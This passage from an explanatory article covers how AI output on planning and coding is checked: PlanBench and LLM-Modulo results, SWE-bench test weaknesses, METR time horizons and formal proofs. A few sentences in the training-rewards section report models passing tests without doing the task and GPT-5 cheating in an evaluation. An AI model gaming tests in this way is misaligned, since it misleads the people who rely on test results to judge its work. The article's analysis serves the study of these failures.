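| Unstack X from Y | X is on Y and clear, and the hand is empty | The hand holds X, and Y is clear |
| Stack X on Y | The hand holds X, and Y is clear | X is on Y and clear, Y is no longer clear, and the hand is empty |

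Suppose block C is on block A, with block B beside them, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C.

```
start      goal

            A
C           B
A  B        C
```

The following plan reads well:

1. Unstack C from A.
2. Pick up B.
3. Stack B on C.
4. Pick up A.
5. Stack A on B.

The plan takes the right approach by freeing the trapped block and then building the tower from the bottom up. But it fails at the second step, because picking up B requires an empty hand and the hand is still holding C. A checker that runs the plan stops there and reports the unmet precondition. Adding "put down C" after the first step makes the plan valid. A reader can easily miss the omission because a person moving real blocks would put C down without thinking about it.

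Researchers usually write the rules in a formal language called PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language) and use a program called VAL to check whether plans are valid. A valid plan can still waste effort. In one example from the PlanBench tests, GPT-4 took six moves to solve a problem that needed four, and the checker correctly accepted its plan.

### The early failures

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) turned problems like these into a standard test for language models. Each prompt contained the rules in plain English and one solved example. InstructGPT-3 solved 41 of 600 Blocksworld problems, and GPT-4, which the researchers added in a later version, solved 206 (34%). GPT-4 also had trouble following plans. Given a sequence of legal actions, it correctly described the resulting state 32% of the time.

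The researchers also replaced the names of the objects, facts and actions with misleading words or random strings, to test whether the models were using the rules in the prompt or memorized text about stacking blocks. Renaming makes no difference to a classical planner, because it doesn't use the names' meanings.

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) report in *Position* that, for prompts without an example, replacing the familiar names reduced GPT-4's correct plans from 210 out of 600 to 1, and Claude 3 Opus's from 356 to 0. Both models had evidently relied on those names.

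OpenAI's o1 models, which reason at length before answering, did much better later that year. According to *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), they solved 247 of 600 problems with misleading names and 224 of 600 with random ones. The classical planner Fast Downward solved all of them in about a quarter of a second each, while the o1 models took one to two minutes per problem.

### Let the model propose and a checker judge

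Kambhampati and colleagues concluded that language models can neither plan nor check plans by themselves. They took the renaming results as a sign that models retrieve plans similar to ones they have seen. They also argued that a model can't be doing a search that takes longer for harder problems, because it spends the same amount of time on each token however hard the problem is. In a footnote, they addressed the objection that a model can write more tokens for harder problems, answering that asking or training a model to work step by step changes the original task.

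They also explained why people had believed that models could plan. Knowing which actions a job involves is different from arranging them so that none interferes with another. Someone who asks for a wedding plan but never carries it out sees only that the model knows the actions. They wrote that such plans "may look reasonable to the lay user" but fail when somebody tries to execute them.

Their remedy, the LLM-Modulo framework, uses the model for suggestions and leaves the verdict to other programs:

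1. The user describes the problem, and the model helps to fill in missing details.
2. The model proposes a plan.
3. The model rewrites the plan in whatever format each checker needs.
4. The checkers examine it. Some test hard constraints, such as preconditions or a budget. Others comment on style, which a language model can do.
5. If every hard constraint is met, the system releases the plan. Otherwise, it combines the complaints into a new prompt and returns to step 2.

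Feedback on a faulty plan can be as short as "try again", or it can list every fault and suggest repairs. For the block plan above, it would be enough to point out that the hand isn't empty at step 2. Programmers use a similar loop when they have a model revise code until it passes its tests.

With VAL as the checker and up to 15 rounds of feedback, models solved 82% of Blocksworld problems and 70% of package-delivery problems. If a model had an independent one-in-three chance on every attempt, it would succeed within 15 attempts 99.8% of the time. The actual rates were lower, probably because the models kept failing on the same hard problems. Even with a checker to reject bad plans, a model still has to produce a good one, and that happened on only about 10% of problems with renamed blocks.

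A separate experiment suggests that a model can't simply act as its own checker. When GPT-4 criticised its own solutions to a kind of map-colouring puzzle, it did worse than with its first answers, because it sometimes rejected a correct solution and ended with a wrong one.

### Models catch up with dedicated planners

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, disproved the general claim that language models can't plan. They generated 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The tasks included stacking blocks, running a lift, delivering packages and making sandwiches for children with allergies. The new problems had up to 477 blocks, and some plans ran to more than 1,000 steps, whereas PlanBench's problems had at most five blocks and needed at most 16 moves.

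Each model received the PDDL rules, two solved examples from other domains and a short checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, and VAL checked its plan. The researchers compared the models with three classical planners, which had 30 minutes per problem and included two winners from the 2023 competition. The table shows how many of the 360 problems each model and planner solved, and includes results from the 2026 revision of the paper.

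| Solver | Familiar names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Some of the models' valid plans had more than 200 steps, and one by GPT-5 had 1,729. Small error rates compound across steps, as they do across the items in Epoch's rubrics. If each step independently had a 99% chance of being legal, only 13% of 200-step plans would be legal throughout.

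Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over the planners is narrow and depends on the choice of domains. It solved 44 sandwich problems to Scorpion Maidu's 23, but only 16 planetary rover problems to the planner's 31. Someone who knew in advance which of the three planners to use in each domain would have solved 253 problems, more than any model did. Google has since released stronger models, which probably score higher.

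The results with random strings are the best answer to the old argument about retrieval. Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that in four of the eight domains it often recognised a renamed puzzle from its structure, for example by noticing that the rules described pushing boxes around a grid. If it had depended on this, it should have done much worse in the other four domains, but it lost seven problems in each group. It also wrote far more reasoning for the renamed problems, which fits the reply that models can handle harder problems by writing more tokens.

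Familiar names still help many models. Without them, GPT-5 lost about a quarter of its solutions and DeepSeek-R1 about 40%. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, isolated the effect by giving an older model, Qwen 2.5-72B, the same 40 Blocksworld problems with more and more of the names replaced. Its share of valid plans fell from 67.5% to 40%, although the problems were no harder. It never declined to answer, so there were no refusals to signal the decline.

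### What it costs, and what nobody guarantees

The classical planners ran on a single processor core with 8 gigabytes of memory and typically solved a problem within seconds. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of memory on specialised chips. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that the language models used orders of magnitude more energy than the planners, even when they solved as many problems.

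The other drawback is that a language model's plan isn't guaranteed to be valid. VAL was needed to tell Gemini 3.1 Pro's 245 valid plans from its 115 failed answers, whereas a classical planner that can't solve a problem in time normally returns no plan. There is still a case for an outside checker, even though the claim that models can't plan no longer holds.

Corrêa and colleagues also accepted any valid plan, however long. Finding the shortest plan is much harder, and classical planners still have a decisive advantage there.

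A model can also write the rules in PDDL and leave a planner to find the plan. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on PlanBench's renamed blocks. GPT-5.4 solved 33% of the problems alone and 100% when it wrote the rules for a planner. Gemini 3 Flash solved 97% either way. A language model marked these answers against reference solutions, so the figures are less reliable than those checked by VAL.

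This division of labour works only if the model writes the right rules, because a planner given the wrong rules will solve the wrong problem. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that on a benchmark called Planetarium, nearly all of the PDDL that models wrote was well formed, but only 25% to 34% of it had the intended meaning. GPT-5.4's perfect score suggests that newer models do better, at least on clearly described puzzles.

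### Good at steps, weaker at what is possible

Planning seems to involve at least two abilities, and they don't improve together. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested open models with up to 27 billion parameters on 1,040 questions about planning problems. Some questions were about single steps, such as what would be true after a particular action. Others were about what could ever happen, such as whether any sequence of actions would make a certain fact true.

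The researchers then looked for the simplest statistical description of which models got which questions right. The best one was

chance of a correct answer = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

where θ₁ and θ₂ are a model's two abilities, b₁ and b₂ are how much of each a question demands, and σ is the same function as in preference training, with values between 0 and 1. Because the two parts are multiplied, strength in one can't make up for weakness in the other. If they are 0.95 and 0.2, the model has a 19% chance of answering correctly.

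Larger models and longer reasoning did better at judging single steps, but barely better at judging what can eventually be reached. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3.5-27B scored 93% on checking plans and 76% on predicting the next state, but 57% on whether a fact could ever become true and 7% on which actions could ever become possible. The pattern has an exception, since the model scored only 39% on listing every action that was possible right away, which is also a single-step task.

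Huang and colleagues tested their interpretation by giving the same model a verified list of everything that could be reached. Its score on reachable facts rose from 57% to 70%. When the model had to write a program to produce the list, its score fell to 35%, mostly because the program described the puzzle incorrectly.

Huang and colleagues didn't test the largest commercial models and acknowledge that those might behave differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro's long valid plans suggest that they could be much better at judging what is reachable. A weakness here would matter in practice because the model also couldn't tell when a goal is impossible.

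*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) included ten impossible tasks among its 50. The four models tested, which were also smaller or older ones, recognised the impossibility in under 10% of attempts. They almost never gave up on a solvable task, so they tended to assume that a plan existed rather than guess at random. A product owner who asks such a model how to halve the gym's losses by next month will probably get a plan whether or not it can be done.

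The same experiment compared writing a complete plan with acting one step at a time. The best combination of model and prompt solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it wrote the plan in advance, but no agent solved more than 40% when it acted step by step. Acting step by step should never be harder, because an agent with enough moves can read the description, write a full plan and then carry it out. The agents changed the state much more often than they checked it, and most failed attempts ended with an action that wasn't possible. More elaborate prompts used 5 to 22 times as many tokens as a direct request, with no clear gain.

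Stronger models can fail in basic ways too. For the latest version of *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (2025), Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal tested eight models between June and September 2026, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT 6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the invalid plans, 58% broke a rule at the first action. In one three-block problem, the small model Gemma 4 26B began by picking up a block from the table, although that block was on top of another one. Armony and colleagues say the models produce "superficially plausible actions" in such cases.

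Those three leading models produced valid plans 46% to 54% of the time, on problems much smaller than the ones in Corrêa and colleagues' comparison. How the researchers presented the rules probably explains much of the difference. Across all eight models, when the prompt included one solved example, 58% of plans were valid with rules in PDDL and 23% with rules in plain English. The researchers left out the roughly one-third of attempts that produced no usable plan, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Product owners write in plain English, so the lower figure is closer to their situation.

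### Writing rules for a backlog

Parts of a backlog can be turned into a planning problem. For the gym app, a team might write these rules:

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Build class tracking | None | The app knows when a class is full |
| Build full-class alerts | The app knows when a class is full | Members get an alert when a place opens |
| Build payment retries | The payment provider allows retries | The app retries failed payments |

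A checker could then reject a backlog that put the alerts before the tracking. Software increasingly supplies such rules itself. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reads a catalogue of software tools and converts each tool's inputs and outputs into preconditions and effects. A classical planner then works out the order in which to use the tools. The system beat a standard agent by up to 28.9 percentage points on tests of tool use. The developers still had to add some rules by hand, such as the rule that a phone needs a mobile connection to send a message, and a language model still had to judge whether each result was what the user had asked for.

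The gym's planning problem is hard mainly because nobody has written parts of it down. The starting state would have to include why members leave. The goal, "fewer subscribers leave", leaves out how many fewer and how much the company would spend to achieve it.

The effects are the hardest part. None of the actions in the table has "fewer subscribers leave" as an effect, so a planner would report that the goal can't be reached. The team could fix that by adding an action, "build class recommendations", with that effect. VAL would then accept a backlog containing only that action, because the plan would be valid under the written rules. The company would still need an A/B test to find out whether building class recommendations leads fewer subscribers to leave.

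## Code checked by automated tests

Most software has no complete set of written rules like the one for Blocksworld, but programmers can specify part of what a program should do with automated tests. A test runs some of the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Many tests finish in seconds, so a model can quickly revise code that fails. Developers can also use the results to train the next model. Code can pass every test and still be wrong, but because of this feedback the gap between plausible and correct is narrower in code than in backlogs or business advice.

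### From a failing test to a passing one

Django, a toolkit for building websites, once had a bug that let people register usernames ending in an invisible line break. "anna" and "anna" plus a line break would look like the same name. Django compared each username with this pattern:

`^[\w.@+-]+$`

The square brackets list the permitted characters, and the dollar sign marks the end of the name. In Python, the language Django uses, a dollar sign also matches just before a final line break, so the extra character got through. The fix replaced the dollar sign with `\Z`, which matches only at the end. Django used the pattern in both its ASCII validator, for names in plain English letters, and its Unicode validator, for names in any alphabet.

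The bug is one of 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that OpenAI built from real problems in 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces the bug report and the fix. The following attempt at it is invented:

1. The model writes a test that submits "anna" plus a line break to each validator and expects a rejection. Both tests fail, which reproduces the bug.
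2. It finds the ASCII pattern and replaces the dollar sign.
3. It runs the tests again. The ASCII test passes, but the Unicode one still fails.
4. It finds the second pattern, makes the same change and runs the tests once more.

| Test | Original code | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASCII validator rejects "anna" plus a line break | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Unicode validator rejects "anna" plus a line break | Fails | Fails | Passes |
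| Both validators accept "anna" | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The last row is a regression test, which should pass both before and after the fix. It catches a fix that breaks something else. SWE-bench uses both kinds of test to grade a model's patch (its proposed change to the code). The model has no access to those tests, so it has to write its own, as in step 1.

A reviewer who saw only the line changed in the first attempt would have found nothing wrong with it, but the failing test showed within seconds that half of the fix was missing. If a set of tests takes 30 seconds, one computer can run it 2,880 times a day, whereas the gym company waits at least a month to learn whether one change kept more subscribers.

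### Test results as training rewards

The same verdicts can serve as the verifiable rewards described earlier, with 1 for an attempt that passes every test and 0 for any other. In a common form of this training, a program compares the reward Rᵢ of each attempt i with the average for the same problem:

advantage of attempt i = Rᵢ − average reward of all the attempts

If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each passing attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each failing one −0.25. Training makes the tokens in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failing attempts less likely. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Developers therefore need problems the model can already solve some of the time.

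This training does not reward a persuasive explanation, but it gives a wrong patch that passes the tests the same advantage of 0.75 as a correct one. Models sometimes pass the tests without doing the task, and METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) mentions many cases of GPT-5 cheating in an evaluation.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, credits reinforcement learning for progress in code and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. The method is harder to apply when success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction, and both difficulties apply to ordering a backlog.

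### How long a task models can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their progress by how long the tasks they complete would take a person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure, called the 50% time horizon. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, has the models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve of roughly this form to each model's results:

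chance of success = σ( β (log h − log t) )

Here t is the time a person needs to do the task, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the same function as in preference training. The horizon h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon is now doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold each year. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. These models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks.

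A model with a 27-hour horizon still fails half the tasks of that length, and METR chose tasks where it could tell whether the model had succeeded. The horizon therefore doesn't mean that a company can hand over every 27-hour job.

METR also gave the models work that is harder to score, such as designing new evaluations of AI for its researchers to judge. Newsroom America reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful, though newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", while those of a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". The bar was evidently somewhat lower than what METR would need to use a design. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at this kind of work too, but METR researcher Matt Putz expects the trends to remain difficult to establish.

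The exact horizons are uncertain even for checkable tasks, because METR often has to estimate how long a person would take. METR's January update, *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026), had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results while allowing for errors in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times were all too high or too low by as much as individual people typically differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3, and a 27-hour horizon would become about 12 or 62 hours.

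A tenfold increase in time horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. None of this casts doubt on the rapid improvement, since models passed the 2-to-30-minute range long ago.

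### Patches that pass but that maintainers would reject

Open-source projects have maintainers, who decide whether to merge a patch, meaning to add it to the project's code. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, METR (2026) compared their decisions with the verdicts of SWE-bench's tests. ("PR" stands for pull request, a request to merge a patch.)

Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, the oldest from 2024 and the newest, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from September 2025. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches that people had written and the projects had merged. They didn't know which patches came from people.

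The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, although all of them had been accepted before. METR treated the rejections as noise in the maintainers' judgment and divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68 to adjust for it. After this adjustment, the share of problems on which the maintainers would merge a model's patch was 24 percentage points below the share on which the patch passed the tests. The gap was 35 points without the adjustment. The published averages imply that maintainers accepted about 37% of the model patches that passed the tests, a little over half the rate for human patches.

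Maintainers could reject a patch that worked because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. But some of the rejected patches failed on what METR calls core functionality, meaning that they didn't solve the reported problem or had bugs of their own. Others solved the problem but broke something else. Both of these groups passed the tests and were still incorrect.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced many more acceptable patches than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but also more that passed the tests and failed on core functionality. With Claude 4 Opus, many patches that would previously have failed the tests passed and fell short only on code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mainly on code quality.

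METR warns against reading the gap as a limit on what models can do. Each model had one attempt and couldn't respond to the maintainer's comments, as a human contributor normally can. Better prompts might also prevent many of the complaints about style. The maintainers reviewed the code without the automated checks they usually run. Current models are much stronger than the ones in the study and may well do better.

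The changes in the study were also small. The human patches altered about 17 lines of code on average, while those in an earlier METR comparison, in which METR staff reviewed one model's work on 18 tasks, averaged over 500. A longer patch gives a model more places to make a mistake that no test covers, so the results for short patches may not carry over to whole features.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

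OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 because it had found that many of the tests rejected correct patches and that models had seen some of the answers, not because incorrect patches had passed.

OpenAI's engineers examined 138 problems that the company's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required a detail that the problem never mentioned. In one case, a correct patch would fail unless it contained a function called `get_annotation`, because the tests tried to load it. Other tests checked for extra features. One problem described a single bug, but its tests came from a patch that had fixed three.

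Those 82 problems make up 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%, only about three points above the 80.9% that the best models had already reached.

METR's maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 problems and would have merged a patch for only one of them. This is compatible with OpenAI's result, although the two seem opposite. OpenAI deliberately picked problems that a strong model kept failing, while METR asked whether particular failed patches were good enough to merge. Most of the patches for a problem can be bad even when its test is unfair.

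The second fault raised scores. SWE-bench's problems and solutions are public, so they can end up in a model's training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. For one of them, its written reasoning correctly named the Django version that introduced a setting the hidden tests required. Gemini 3 Flash, given only the identification number of the username problem, reproduced the bug report and the fix, including the line numbers. Its patch would pass the tests, but that would not show whether the model could fix a similar bug in a company's private code.

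OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but about 30% of the tasks are broken. If so, a model that passed only the sound tasks would score at most about 70%, so the top model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

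Some of the broken tasks have tests that check too little, so an incomplete patch can pass. Human reviewers judged this the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks, or about 69, while an automated review put the figure at 4.1%. The human reviewers were engineers with more practice in reading code than most people who will rely on it. Even with the correct solution in front of them, they needed five opinions per task to settle which tests were adequate.

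### How much a pass should raise confidence

The value of a passing test depends on how many wrong patches would pass it too. Let c be the share of patches that are correct and f the share of wrong patches that pass. If every correct patch passes, Bayes' theorem gives

chance that a passing patch is correct = c / (c + (1 − c) f)

Suppose a model writes 100 patches, of which 60 are correct and 40 are wrong.

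| Share of wrong patches that pass | Correct patches that pass | Wrong patches that pass | Chance that a pass is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60 | 12 | 83% |
| 80% | 60 | 32 | 65% |

With the weaker tests, a pass raises confidence only from 60% to 65%. A team that saw only that each patch had passed couldn't tell which row applied to it.

The three username tests are weak. A patch that rejected every name of five or more characters would pass all of them, because "anna" has four characters and adding the line break makes five. Nobody would write that patch in good faith, but it shows how little three tests establish. Aniva, Sun and colleagues argue in a position paper that no finite set of tests can, in general, separate correct code from code that is merely plausible, and that coding benchmarks should require proofs.

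Retrying until the tests pass can still produce a wrong patch. Suppose each new attempt has the same chances as the first. With the stronger tests, 60% of attempts are correct and pass, 12% are wrong and pass, and 28% fail and lead to another attempt. The loop almost always ends with a pass, and the final patch is correct 83% of the time. That is better than the 60% for a single unchecked attempt, but more retries can't raise it, because the loop also ends when a wrong patch passes.

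Passing the tests is weaker evidence of correctness when the problem is harder. If only 10% of attempts are correct and all of those pass, but 30% of the wrong ones pass too, an attempt that passes has a 27% chance of being correct. A pass that comes after a loop has run all night on a difficult bug is therefore more suspect than one that comes immediately.

Better tests help. If a second set of tests catches 70% of the 12 wrong patches that passed the first, fewer than four remain, and a patch that passes both sets is correct 94% of the time. This assumes the second set catches mistakes the first set misses. When the same model writes the patch and both sets of tests, it may build the same misunderstanding into all three. For example, a model that didn't know Django had a second username pattern would be very unlikely to write a test for it.

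### Proofs for 123 software libraries

A test checks one input at a time, and there are more than 10³⁸ possible inputs of just 16 characters. In formal verification, someone states a property, such as "this program never writes outside its own memory", in a mathematical language, and a proof shows that the property holds for every input. A small, trusted program checks each step of the proof, so it doesn't matter whether a person or a language model wrote the proof.

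Until recently, formal verification took too much expert work for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) gives the example of seL4, an operating system core of only about 8,700 lines of code that took 20 person-years to verify.

Anthropic and its partner Theorem had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs use. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, notes that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by feeding programs huge numbers of generated inputs. Each library already had small test programs for this purpose, and the researchers automatically turned these into formal specifications.

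The Russian technology site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude proved the test programs would not crash on any input of up to 64 megabytes. The proofs cover the compiled code, which is the instructions a processor runs. A typical proof took about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, but nobody needs to read it because the checker verifies it automatically.

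A proof attempt can also reveal a bug. If a program can crash, any attempt to prove that it can't will fail, and the step where the proof fails often points to the cause. Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that years of testing with generated inputs had missed. It sometimes had to repair a library before it could prove anything about the code.

Apart from the plan checker for puzzles, this is the strictest check on a model's work in the cases so far. But the proofs cover only the stated property, so a library for reading images could return a blank picture every time without ever making a memory error. The guarantee also covers only test programs that do one thing at a time on RISC-V processors. A version compiled for another kind of processor needs its own proof because it contains different instructions.

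Claude proved a stronger result about the Linux kernel code that handles the zlib compression format. Few programs have a published standard to check them against, but this format has one, and it served as the specification. The proof therefore covers whether the code does what it is supposed to do, as well as whether it crashes.

### When the specification is wrong

As models make proofs easier to produce, more depends on whether someone stated the right property to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a company that verifies software, describe in *The proof is in the spec* how a proof can be valid but useless. One example starts with the mistaken claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45, since adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. A model translated the claim into Lean, a language for checkable proofs, and declared x to be a natural number. No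 natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

A specification can also describe the wrong program. Researchers asked Claude for a formal description of how the database Etcd keeps its copies in agreement. Etcd uses a well-known method called Raft, and Claude returned essentially the description in the original Raft paper. It passed every check but had little to do with how Etcd's code works. In the same set of tests, leading models' descriptions scored almost 100% for correct syntax but about 46% for matching the real code.

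A backlog makes the same mistake when it follows general advice about subscribers and ignores the gym's billing data. The mistake is harder to spot in a formal specification, because fewer people can read it and the checker's approval looks final.

Even a sound proof assumes that something outside it behaves as described. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that running generated inputs through a version of zlib verified in Lean exposed a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting software the program needs to run. Proving properties of compiled code, as Anthropic did, removes some of these assumptions but cannot remove all of them.

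### A working feature that nobody needed

Tests and proofs start after someone has decided what to build. The gym app's developers can't charge real cards hundreds of times a day, so they test payment retries with a stand-in for the payment provider. The stand-in declines the first payment and accepts the second. The tests can show that the app retries at the right time and keeps the member's account open.

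But the developers wrote the stand-in bank's replies, so the tests can't show how often a real bank would accept the second payment. That rate determines whether retries belong at the top of the backlog.

A coding agent could probably build the attendance streak in an afternoon, test it on hundreds of invented booking histories, and prove that the count is right for every possible history. But a correct count wouldn't keep members from cancelling if they don't care about their streak.
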